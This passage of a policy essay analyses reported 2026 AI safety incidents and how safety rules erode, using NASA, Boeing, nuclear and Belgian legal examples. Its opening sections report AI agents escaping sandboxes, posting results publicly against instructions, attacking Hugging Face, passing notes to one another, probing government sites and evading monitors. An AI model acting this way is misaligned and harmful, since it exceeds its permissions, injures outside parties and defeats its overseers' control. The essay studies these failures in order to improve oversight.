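OpenAI had faced a smaller version of the problem earlier in the year, when it gave some staff a model that could work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up at a barrier, while this one often kept trying. In one test it spent an hour getting past its sandbox, then posted its results on a public website despite instructions to use only an internal channel. OpenAI paused access and noted that each step a model takes can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome of the whole sequence. It therefore built a monitor that reviews the sequence, and it turned the failures into new tests.

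Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. In one, the model tried and failed to access other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Both actions look mild partly because they failed, and the near-miss experiments showed how easily people judge a decision by its outcome.

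The same post, dated July 20, reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since the model's return several weeks earlier. A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the post concerned a model in use under the new safeguards, while the attack came from a hacking test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for that test. OpenAI had learned from the first incident but had not applied the lesson to the tests where its agents were trying hardest to break into systems.

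There were also more direct warnings. OpenAI conceded in its own report, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that it missed several signs of agents breaking out of test environments and failed to act on them. Gioino adds that agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Better monitoring could help a company catch signs it would otherwise miss, but it alone would not stop a company from seeing a sign and carrying on, which is closer to what happened with the shuttle's seals.

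Detection was also poor. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

### How long work stopped

OpenAI stopped work in August, which NASA never did over the O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety during the pause. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

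Just over three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause that followed was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered both the training and internal use of the most advanced models. OpenAI described the restart and its conditions on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

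How long a pause should last depends on the work to be done, so a short one isn't a bad sign in itself. Eleven days may be enough to find and patch many software flaws, but it is hardly enough to discover why models look for them.

### Fixing the flaw and fixing the tendency

A model escapes when its sandbox has a weakness and the model is inclined to use it. OpenAI's repairs in September dealt mainly with the weaknesses. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access blocked.

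The same article describes a pilot review that METR and Redwood did earlier in the year and published on October 22. They found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The investigation of the July attack had not covered OpenAI's planned repairs either.

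Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure is harder to remove. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. An automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. A repeat is therefore less likely if OpenAI keeps these protections on during tests, but the company could also have prevented much of the July behavior with tools available to it.

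Even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many attempts. Suppose one test run in 100 leads to an attempt to break into other systems, and the protections cut that to one in 10,000. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and 30,000 runs would still lead to about three attempts on average. Even three could be too many, because one agent's message board attracted more than 50 other agents within hours.

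### Whether the accepted level of risk moved

OpenAI wanted its agents isolated from one another during the July test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its controls should also have kept them off the internet. After the September repairs, the company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It presented this as a finding about its existing protections, not as its rule for restarting. If this became the rule, it would be weaker than isolation, because it would allow routes that are difficult to use or that monitors can see.

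OpenAI made other changes that tightened its practices. It now monitors whole sequences of actions, and after the September failure it trained its most advanced models without internet access.

OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of a working standard than a new policy paragraph would be. But customers don't want a model that ignores instructions either, and OpenAI had a substitute ready in GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, which it launched at a fifth of Astra's price. The standard would face a harder test if safety staff wanted to withhold a model that customers loved.

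The September incident was a recurrence of the July failure only under a broad definition. The weakness was different, the damage was much smaller, and OpenAI contained the model, but agents had again reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. NASA often treated new damage as a separate problem because its details differed. The broader definition is better for safety because a company that counts only exact repetitions can have monthly escapes without recording a recurrence.

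### Anthropic's disclosures and its delay

Anthropic had the same weakness. Its models hacked three companies during tests that, Gioino reports, lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Both companies therefore protected their customers better than they protected outsiders from their experiments.

Anthropic has also published a figure that outsiders can track. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Opus 5.5, a Claude model released in September, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. If Anthropic keeps the test, this figure can serve as a dated baseline for comparing later models.

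Anthropic's delay in November was unusual because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced that pretraining of the next model, the first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, would start in January instead of November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him calling the step proactive. Anthropic had used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from building capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, so the delay will slow progress by less than six weeks. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

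Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to stop a model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure.

The wait matters more because a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. That is close to the doubling that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set as its threshold for automated research. The two figures may use different baselines, so the study doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it suggests that someone should compare them soon.

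### Erosion or learning?

The September escape could be evidence of erosion, since it came ten weeks after the July attack and after a pause intended to strengthen safety. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal in June, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thought the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to end the pause.

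Pressure to resume quickly is unlikely to ease. cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of December 2026, says that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, roughly 20 percent below its target. The report attributes the shortfall largely to the slow start of a newer model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from canceling its next release than it had in September.

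OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak openly. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and cited violations of its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if staff do become more cautious, a drop in incident reports would no longer be good evidence that incidents had become rarer.

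There is also good evidence that OpenAI has learned from incidents. It published its failures, let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts, halted training twice and gave up a release. Its disclosure of the July attack deserves only modest credit, because Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion. But OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, which some of them might never have discovered otherwise.

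On balance, this doesn't yet look like normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the July attack the company's "most severe" incident, and OpenAI has not redefined escapes as ordinary. But like NASA, it has a habit of repairing the visible damage and resuming before it has removed the underlying cause. Normalization could still follow. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them only attempts during tests. Staff can't treat that many events as emergencies, so they have to sort them, and a "low severity" category could come to make incidents seem acceptable, as NASA's "in-family" label did for foam loss.

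### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI saw the episode with its long-running model as support for iterative deployment. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should begin with limited, monitored use, stop when problems appear and expand access after fixing them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, came to the opposite conclusion. He resigned and published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him describing iterative deployment as trial and error, which by its nature "guarantees periodic failures". He adds that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports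 that his examples include a shutdown mechanism that failed to stop a rogue agent.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. In extracts that thezvi reproduces, he says that in three and a half years he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks companies need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody knows how to ensure that a model makes safe choices when people aren't watching. News reports often quote his line that the time for trial and error is over, but in the essay he says this is true if companies can no longer count on learning from their mistakes.

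Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with him and regretted having helped to spread the term "iterative deployment". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the method had been a great success. If further scaling has turned out to be too dangerous, roon argued, people know that because of iterative deployment. Brundage then narrowed his objection to releasing products with known flaws when doing so speeds up sales and teaches nothing. He still favors learning from experience what can't be learned any other way.

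His distinction can be applied by asking what a developer expects to learn from a release that it could not learn more safely. The long-running model passes this test fairly well, since limited use revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The July attack passes only partly. It showed that hundreds of agents could organize themselves, which surprised even specialists, but OpenAI already had evidence that agents were escaping.

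The attack also fits neither side's argument well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. A more cautious policy on public releases would therefore not have prevented the attack, nor was it revealed by releasing models gradually. Robinson's wider complaint about trial and error still applies, because companies can experiment carelessly without releasing anything.

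In an official response quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI said it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The pauses and the canceled release support the claim about pausing and holding back, but the July attack counts against the claim that OpenAI keeps capabilities within what it can safely manage. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, was more receptive and called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

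Robinson's remedy has limits. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from accidents, so they are only partly an alternative to trial and error. The shuttle program had experienced engineers, formal reviews and a backup seal, but it still came to accept a danger it had once considered unacceptable. Expertise from those industries would help AI companies most if it included knowledge of how safeguards there wore down. thezvi objects that even an excellent safety culture of this kind would not be enough for systems more intelligent than people.

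Roon is right that experience revealed the danger, but that doesn't make it an acceptable way to find dangers. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the company acts on what it learns and whether people can recover from the failure. People could recover from the July attack, although one of the investigators warns in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last major warning. Some of the harm that taught OpenAI this lesson also fell on Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

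## How to write rules that are hard to loosen unnoticed

A company that repairs the damage from an incident and goes back to work may come to accept more risk than before without deciding to. Some rules make this easier than others. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules are unlikely to be enough on their own, because organizations drift even while following their rules. But a well-written rule can at least force people who loosen it to do so openly and give a reason.

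Two recent texts address this problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

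### Absolute and relative limits

The rule that let each AI release commit 10 percent more unauthorized actions than the last was a relative limit, and it allowed the rate to climb from 10 per million hours to 67 in twenty releases. Under a fixed ceiling of 12 per million hours, the first release would have passed at 11, but the developer would have had to improve the second, at 12.1, before releasing it.

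The EU Code uses both kinds of limit. For each of the main risks, such as help with biological weapons, developers define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. These limits are absolute, although the developer chooses them.

But a developer can give outside evaluators less access to a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. These small increases could add up over a series of models. The Code reduces that danger by requiring the reference model to have completed a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out.

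The Code's security rule is more exposed to drift. Developers don't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable for any single model, since a thief would gain little. But each stronger open-weight release raises the level of capability that developers may leave unprotected.

A fixed ceiling can also fail if it limits only the rate of incidents per use. When people use a model ten times as much and the rate stays the same, there are ten times as many incidents.

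| Hours of use in a year | Unauthorized actions per million hours | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1 billion | 12 | 12,000 |
| 1 billion | 6 | 6,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 1,200 |

In the third row, the developer can truthfully report that it has halved the rate, although the total is five times what it was. A second ceiling, on the yearly total, would prevent this. It should cover all of a developer's models together, or the company could stay under it by dividing its users between two models. A total ceiling may be too strict for minor harms, because a popular product also does more good. It makes more sense for serious harms that people outside the company have to bear. The EU Code lists a risk's growth with the model's reach as one characteristic of systemic risk, but sets no ceiling on totals.

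### If-then commitments

Most promises in safety frameworks are *if-then commitments*, which require the developer to take a particular step if a model crosses a threshold. A company can more easily agree to an expensive step before it has a finished product to sell, and it never has to pay for that step if the danger does not appear.

Such a promise fails when the "if" is vague, because the company can avoid acting without rewording it. After Google DeepMind removed "2x" and the dated baseline from its threshold for automated research, two people could look at the same measurements and disagree about whether a model had crossed it. A promise also fails when the company can revise the "then", as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, because the company can admit that a model is dangerous and still do less than it originally promised.

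A precise "if" specifies the test, the threshold score, how hard testers must try to draw out the ability, and what happens if the result is unclear. A company could protect the "then" by fixing it for each model when training starts, so that any later revision applies only to future models.

Even a precise commitment does little good if the danger arises before the safeguards are ready. The EU Code therefore asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and to explain their assumptions. These estimates may be wrong, but they give developers a date to work toward and give the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, something to check.

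### The burden of proof at each release

Under the EU Code, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss an ability or its safeguards fail. Inconclusive evidence should therefore stop a release, as it should have stopped Challenger's launch. SB 53 is less strict, since it requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and to follow its own framework, but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

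The burden of proof matters most when a test cannot settle the question. Suppose a developer tests a model for a million hours against the ceiling of 12 unauthorized actions, and the actions occur independently. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 12, the developer would have to see no more than 6. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 12, a critic would have to see at least 19. With any count from 7 to 18, neither side can prove its case, so whether the model is released depends on who had the burden of proof.

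The original version, with a rate of 10, would usually fall into that range. A strict burden of proof therefore means much more testing for a model close to the ceiling. A model with a true rate of 11 would need more than 30 million hours to have a 50 percent chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 3 would pass the million-hour test about 97 percent of the time. The rule rewards developers who stay well below the ceiling, though small companies may find it harder to afford the tests.

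Barkett and colleagues want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, independent of how earlier models behaved after release. They also recommend that before each release, staff work out a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to failure. This exposes assumptions that a series of successes can hide.

None of this helps much if the same company produces the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. NASA's managers approved the eroding seals after formal reviews with data and signatures. The EU Code lets developers make the first decision, though they must justify their conclusion to the AI Office. This is one reason to involve outside auditors.

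### Waivers that expire

Sometimes it is safer to proceed with a model that misses a requirement. For example, the second release might have a rate of 12.1 but fix a serious security flaw in the first. An expiring waiver lets that release pass and leaves the ceiling at 12. The developer must then cut the third release's rate by about 10 percent, from the 13.3 it would have reached under the old rule. If managers had raised the ceiling to 12.1 instead, the next reviewers would have compared 13.3 with 12.1 and seen another modest increase.

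The waiver also needs an end date. If it expires only when the third release appears, the developer can keep the second release in use indefinitely by postponing the third. On the end date, the developer should have to fix the second release or withdraw it.

Similarly, under the EU Code, if a reference model turns out not to be safe, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A Belgian case shows how a time limit can be removed. Lavrysen (2022), in *Environmental cases before the Belgian Constitutional Court*, describes a law that turned temporary environmental permits into permanent ones without the assessment that EU law required. The court, of which he was president, annulled that provision in 2016.

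Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine. Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint each covered one shuttle flight, but he issued them for six flights in a row, so the constraint never stopped a launch. To prevent this, a rule can limit the number of renewals and require a more senior person to approve each one. The applicant should also have to show progress on the repair since the last waiver, because repeating the same argument doesn't justify another extension.

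### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Environmental lawyers use the term *non-regression* for a kind of ratchet, the principle that governments may not weaken their existing levels of environmental protection. Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, describe it as a "so-called" principle that is still emerging in international law. But courts in some countries already use it to strike down laws.

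Belgian judges derive the standstill obligation from the 1994 constitutional right to a healthy environment. According to Lavrysen, they first ask whether a new law significantly reduces protection. If so, it can stand only when reasons of public interest justify the reduction. By early 2022, the court had found violations in nine environmental cases, most of them since 2019. It upheld nearly all stricter rules against complaints from businesses and landowners.

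For example, a 2022 Brussels decree scheduled a phased ban on polluting vehicles, with older diesel cars to be banned from January 2025. In March 2025, the regional government postponed that step until the end of 2026, arguing that this merely kept things as they were because the ban had not yet taken effect in practice. According to PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ* (2025), a court rejected this argument and used the schedule itself as the baseline.

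The government also said that it wanted to protect people on low incomes. The court found no concrete evidence that low-income people owned most of the dirtiest cars, and pointed out that poorer residents suffer most from pollution. It also objected that the delay applied to everyone, when the government could have helped those in need. The court suspended the postponement in September and annulled it in December (Belgian Constitutional Court, 2025). For an AI developer, the equivalent baseline would include the safeguards it has promised for future models as well as those it already uses.

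The court had forbidden officials to postpone the rule, but Brussels still wasn't collecting fines at the end of March 2026, according to newmobility.news' *Still no LEZ fines in Brussels* (2026). The groups that had won the case called this a "disguised suspension" of the law.

The principle has also constrained governments elsewhere. Hungary's Constitutional Court blocked an amendment that threatened underground water reserves by letting households drill wells without a permit. Sulyok (2023) adds that the court struck down limits on the authorities' power to restrict logging in private forests. In France, the principle binds the government when it writes regulations, but opponents of a single project cannot rely on it directly. The Tribunal administratif de La Réunion (2017) applied that distinction in a case about a permit for an animal park. A company could exploit a similar gap by keeping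 its framework intact and granting exceptions one model at a time.

Belgium's exception for insignificant reductions lets a government weaken protection gradually if each new law becomes the next baseline. Ten successive cuts of 4 percent would remove about a third of the original protection, even if no single cut counted as significant. The Paris Agreement's rule on pledges has the same weakness, because it compares each pledge only with the last. A better test would add up all the reductions since the original law.

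Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code makes loosening a rule harder than tightening one. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a safeguard and release a model before publishing the change. A ratchet for AI could let companies tighten a rule immediately but require them to publish any proposal to loosen one, with the safety evidence for it, before it takes effect. Waiting for a court may not be enough, because the Belgian judges took almost six months to suspend the Brussels postponement, and an AI developer may release more than one model in that time.

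### A list of every change

The EU Code requires a company that revises its framework to record how and why in a changelog, and to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. SB 53 requires companies to justify a "material modification" but does not define the term, so they have some freedom to decide which changes need a justification.

Zhu found that developers had not clearly announced 64 percent of their material changes, and argues that both sets of rules require the wrong document. A justification can explain why a framework changed without mentioning a particular promise, and a changelog can meet the EU requirement with a general phrase about updating safeguards. Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*, which would require developers to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text.

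In an earlier version of its framework, for instance, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Under Zhu's proposal, the changelog would have needed an entry saying that OpenAI had weakened its commitment to outside access. A company might still have good reasons for such a change, but it would have to defend it in public.

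There is little sign so far that the existing duty makes revisions clearer. Zhu examined three revisions from before SB 53 took effect and five from after. Developers did not clearly announce 60 percent of the changes in the earlier revisions and 67 percent in the later ones, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

A redline, which shows every edit, would satisfy Zhu's proposal. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions but did not for version 3.0, its largest revision, so voluntary practice can fail when readers need it most. A company could also bury an important deletion among hundreds of harmless corrections. A redline published with a short list of material changes would be harder to misuse, since readers could check each against the other.

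Companies would still decide which changes to call material and how to label them, so false labels need a penalty. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the companies subject to the law's strictest duties, which all have more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Office could also check the lists itself, because it receives every version and can compare them.

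### Reviews on fixed dates

When a rule sets fixed dates for reviews, they can start without anyone having to recognize an incident as a warning. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The EU Code requires an assessment every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable.

Neither text calls for a comparison with the original framework. The EU assessment covers how well the developer has followed its framework since the last assessment, and whether the framework suits the models the developer expects to build over the next 12 months. Both checks are useful, but a company could do well on them every year while its commitments weakened.

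A yearly review could include a table with one row for every commitment in the first version, giving its original wording, its current wording and the evidence for any change. New commitments would go in a separate table, so that a long list of additions could not hide a missing safeguard. The developer should keep the original files somewhere it cannot alter them.

If reviews happen only once a year, several models may come out between them. Before each launch, a developer could review the few commitments that could stop a release, and it could still review the full list once a year. Reviews can also become a formality, especially if the same people approve the same table every time. Publishing the table would let other people notice when a row changes.

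### When a rule should bend

Rules that are hard to loosen can preserve a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The AI Act, for example, sets an early threshold that may not last. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They recommend reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years.

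California's threshold is ten times as high, but it could become outdated too. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Raising such a threshold may be sensible if it keeps regulators focused on the most dangerous models, but it would be erosion if legislators did so only because too many companies had complained.

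People may also ignore or abolish a rule they can't amend. Under French law, environmental protection can only improve, in light of current scientific knowledge. Soon after court decisions in December 2017 applied this principle, some deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed repealing it, complaining of slower procedures and legal uncertainty. Belgium's more flexible version has lasted longer, but officials in Brussels did not enforce the ban on older cars. Two countries are not enough to show that flexibility makes a rule last.

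The Belgian limit on radiation from sources such as mobile phone masts is a better example of how to loosen a rule. Legislators had set it very low as a precaution and later quadrupled it. Lavrysen reports that the court accepted the change because it followed thorough research and consultation with experts, and noted that the new limit was still about 50 times stricter than an international guideline. Better evidence was a legitimate reason to relax the original limit because that limit had been a response to uncertainty.

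When AI developers and lawmakers adopt a limit, they can prepare for such changes by stating what evidence would justify raising it. For the ceiling on unauthorized actions, that might be proof that most of the actions counted toward it are harmless, or that new defenses stop them from causing damage. If a developer urgently needs to exceed the ceiling before it has that evidence, it can apply for a waiver with an end date.

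## Who should have the power to inspect and to stop

A rule that allows exceptions only when there is good evidence for them still needs someone to judge that evidence. If the company that wants to proceed is also the judge, the standard can slip while its wording stays the same, as it did at NASA. An outside inspector can prevent this only by finding out what is really going on and getting someone to act on it. Much depends on the answers to four questions:

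1. Who pays the inspector?
2. Who can refuse access?
3. Who can halt the work?
4. Who can publish the findings?

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA had safety offices before both shuttle accidents. Vaughan explains that these offices depended on the rest of the agency for money and authority, could not run their own tests, and heard about a problem only if engineers had already called it serious. An external safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each field center still reported to that center's director and drew their budgets from the activities they oversaw.

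After the loss of Columbia, the accident board asked for an independent technical authority, paid directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement or decide what counted as an anomaly. Managers had come to accept burned seals and falling foam through those kinds of decisions.

NASA rushed to design a new engineering and safety center before the board's report came out, then learned that the board wanted something else. The center could re-examine recurring problems that engineers had dismissed, but Vaughan doubted it had the power to reverse their decisions. NASA then made its chief engineer the technical authority, but within a few years it had moved much of that role to the engineering departments of its field centers. The engineers who took on the role did not report to the shuttle's program managers, but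 they worked under center directors who also wanted the program to succeed.

On the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off the fuel tank and missed the shuttle. NASA grounded the shuttles for almost a year, which it had not done for foam before Columbia. When it prepared to fly again, the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another area of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could wait for rescue on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

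The evidence that the process had improved is that the objection reached the top of the agency in writing and the person who overruled it did so openly, not that the flight ended safely. Still, the inspectors could not stop the launch. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but that only rules out a risk above about 13 percent per flight, so it doesn't show how much the reforms helped.

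### When the manufacturer employs the inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's own staff did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

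The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. When FAA engineers raised concerns about certification, their managers overruled them. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

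The power to stop is of little use if the inspector is reluctant to use it. The FAA, unlike the inspectors at NASA, had the legal power to stop flights. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the design, if not fixed, would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them only after the second crash, and later than most foreign regulators.

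Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with them. But in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. The FAA then capped Boeing's production of the plane and didn't raise the cap until October 2025. It also began to return some delegated work, letting Boeing certify some finished planes in alternate weeks while FAA inspectors certified them in the other weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust if the FAA compares the results, because the agency still does enough of the work to notice if Boeing's standards slip.

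### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the missing bolts and blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight. It could fault the FAA because it is independent of it. Congress funds the NTSB, which can compel companies to produce evidence and publishes its conclusions. Manufacturers' engineers contribute their expertise when it gathers facts but do not take part in its analysis. Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

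However, the NTSB can only recommend changes. Around 1970, it began asking for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020. An agency with the same powers over AI could explain an accident thoroughly, and companies could still ignore its advice for years.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of near misses. In 1974, an airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the other airline. The FAA set up a national reporting program, then handed it to NASA because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

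The Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential, though Barkett and colleagues call it anonymous. People give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions, and NASA removes the names before it shares the report. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. The system's benefit to safety is also hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training.

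A similar system would suit AI. Many of the warning signs at OpenAI appeared in its internal tests, and employees at one company can't easily learn what went wrong at another. But an AI company has less reason than an airline to welcome such reports, because a description of a failure may reveal how the company trains its models.

### Ten-yearly reviews and the Nimrod safety case

Many countries require a thorough safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. The operator pays for the review and carries it out, and the regulator decides whether the plant may keep running. Engineers check how the plant has aged and compare it with current standards as well as with its original design. Such a review can tighten a standard when nothing has gone wrong. In 2021, for example, the French regulator let 32 older reactors run beyond 40 years on condition that their operator, EDF, upgraded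 them to bring them closer to the newest designs.

Reviews can also leave out the most important danger. Japan had periodic reviews before the Fukushima accident of 2011, but the International Atomic Energy Agency later found that Japan's rules on these reviews and on re-evaluating hazards fell short of international practice. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters, far above the height the plant could withstand, but had not acted on this estimate. Nobody knows how many accidents periodic reviews have prevented, because severe nuclear accidents are too rare to compare countries usefully.

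The Nimrod case shows that a safety review can offer little protection. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the aircraft, the Ministry of Defence had paid for it, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

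Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, BAE Systems and QinetiQ all treated the aircraft's safety case as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. BAE presented its work as finished with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open and more than 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ endorsed the result without checking it properly. The people preparing the safety case also rated as improbable the danger that probably destroyed a Nimrod in 2006.

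The government created a new regulator for military aviation the following year, but its effect cannot be measured because there have been too few accidents, and aircraft and missions have changed too much. AI developers increasingly write safety cases too, and an independent reviewer's signature adds nothing to them if the reviewer starts from the author's assumption that the system is safe.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

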